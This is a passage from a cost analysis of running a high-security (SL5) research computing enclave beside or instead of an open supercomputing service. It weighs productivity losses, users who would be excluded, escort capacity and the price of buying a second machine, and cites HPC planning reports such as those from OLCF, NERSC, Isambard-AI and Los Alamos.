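No published study appears to compare the output of similar research groups on open and closed computers. The available evidence is mostly descriptive and comes from centers with far weaker security than SL5.

Security already hinders some work at open computing centers. *Designing FAIR Workflows at OLCF* (2025), about Oak Ridge's open computing center, lists security constraints among the obstacles to collaboration between projects. *US ATLAS and US CMS HPC and Cloud Blueprint* (2023), a planning document for two particle physics experiments, finds that the most powerful open machines in the United States often have very restricted outside connections, partly for security. It considers centers such as NERSC a better fit for the experiments, partly because they are less restricted and partly because the biggest machines rely on GPUs. *Software and Computing for Small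 HEP Experiments* ranks security and policy among users' biggest challenges and reports that NERSC had to change policies to support experiments that needed results in near real time.

An air gap also limits researchers to whatever their existing hardware can run. *Protecting sensitive research data and meeting researchers needs* (2017) gives this as a reason Duke University preferred a protected network of virtual machines for confidential research data, since even good hardware soon becomes a "little box". If frontier models outgrew a one-rack enclave after three years, the center would have to buy another rack early or keep studying old models.

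Suppose 400 researchers use the closed system and each costs $100,000 a year. If the system slows their work so that it takes 10% longer, the loss is roughly $4 million a year. If work takes 50% longer, they finish a third less of it, and the loss is about $13 million a year, almost as much as the enclave's yearly cost in the high case.

### Excluded users and a second machine

Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year. The purchase price spread over five years, plus the running cost, comes to about $19,000 per user a year. If a rebuilt center admitted 200 vetted users and turned away the other 3,800, replacing their computing time would cost about $74 million a year. That is more than the rebuild itself, which would cost an average of $67 million a year in the high case.

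An enclave leaves these users on the open machine, but few of them could use the protected model in person. Two escort posts provide 4,160 hours of escort time a year. If each escort can watch three visitors at once and a visit lasts two hours, the enclave can take 6,240 visits a year, about one and a half per user. Staff could serve many more people by carrying batches of questions in and answers out.

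Laboratories that do both open and secret work tend to avoid the choice by running several machines. Los Alamos, which moved Venado to its classified network, is now buying two more supercomputers together. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) lists them as Mission and Vision, with full deployment expected in 2027 and 2028. The same company will build both on the same Nvidia platform. The announcement gives no prices and doesn't specify which machine will do classified work, so it illustrates the practice of running several machines but can't be used to estimate the extra cost.

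For a university, a second full-size machine would cost about $390 million over five years, including running costs. A center that rebuilt for SL5 and kept its current open service would therefore need $500 million to $725 million beyond the normal cost of its current machine. Buying two identical machines would save some effort on spare parts, training and software. Engineers could tune programs on the open machine before the closed machine's staff tested and signed them. Staff would still have to carry each update to the closed machine by hand, and engineers without the right vetting could work only on the open machine.
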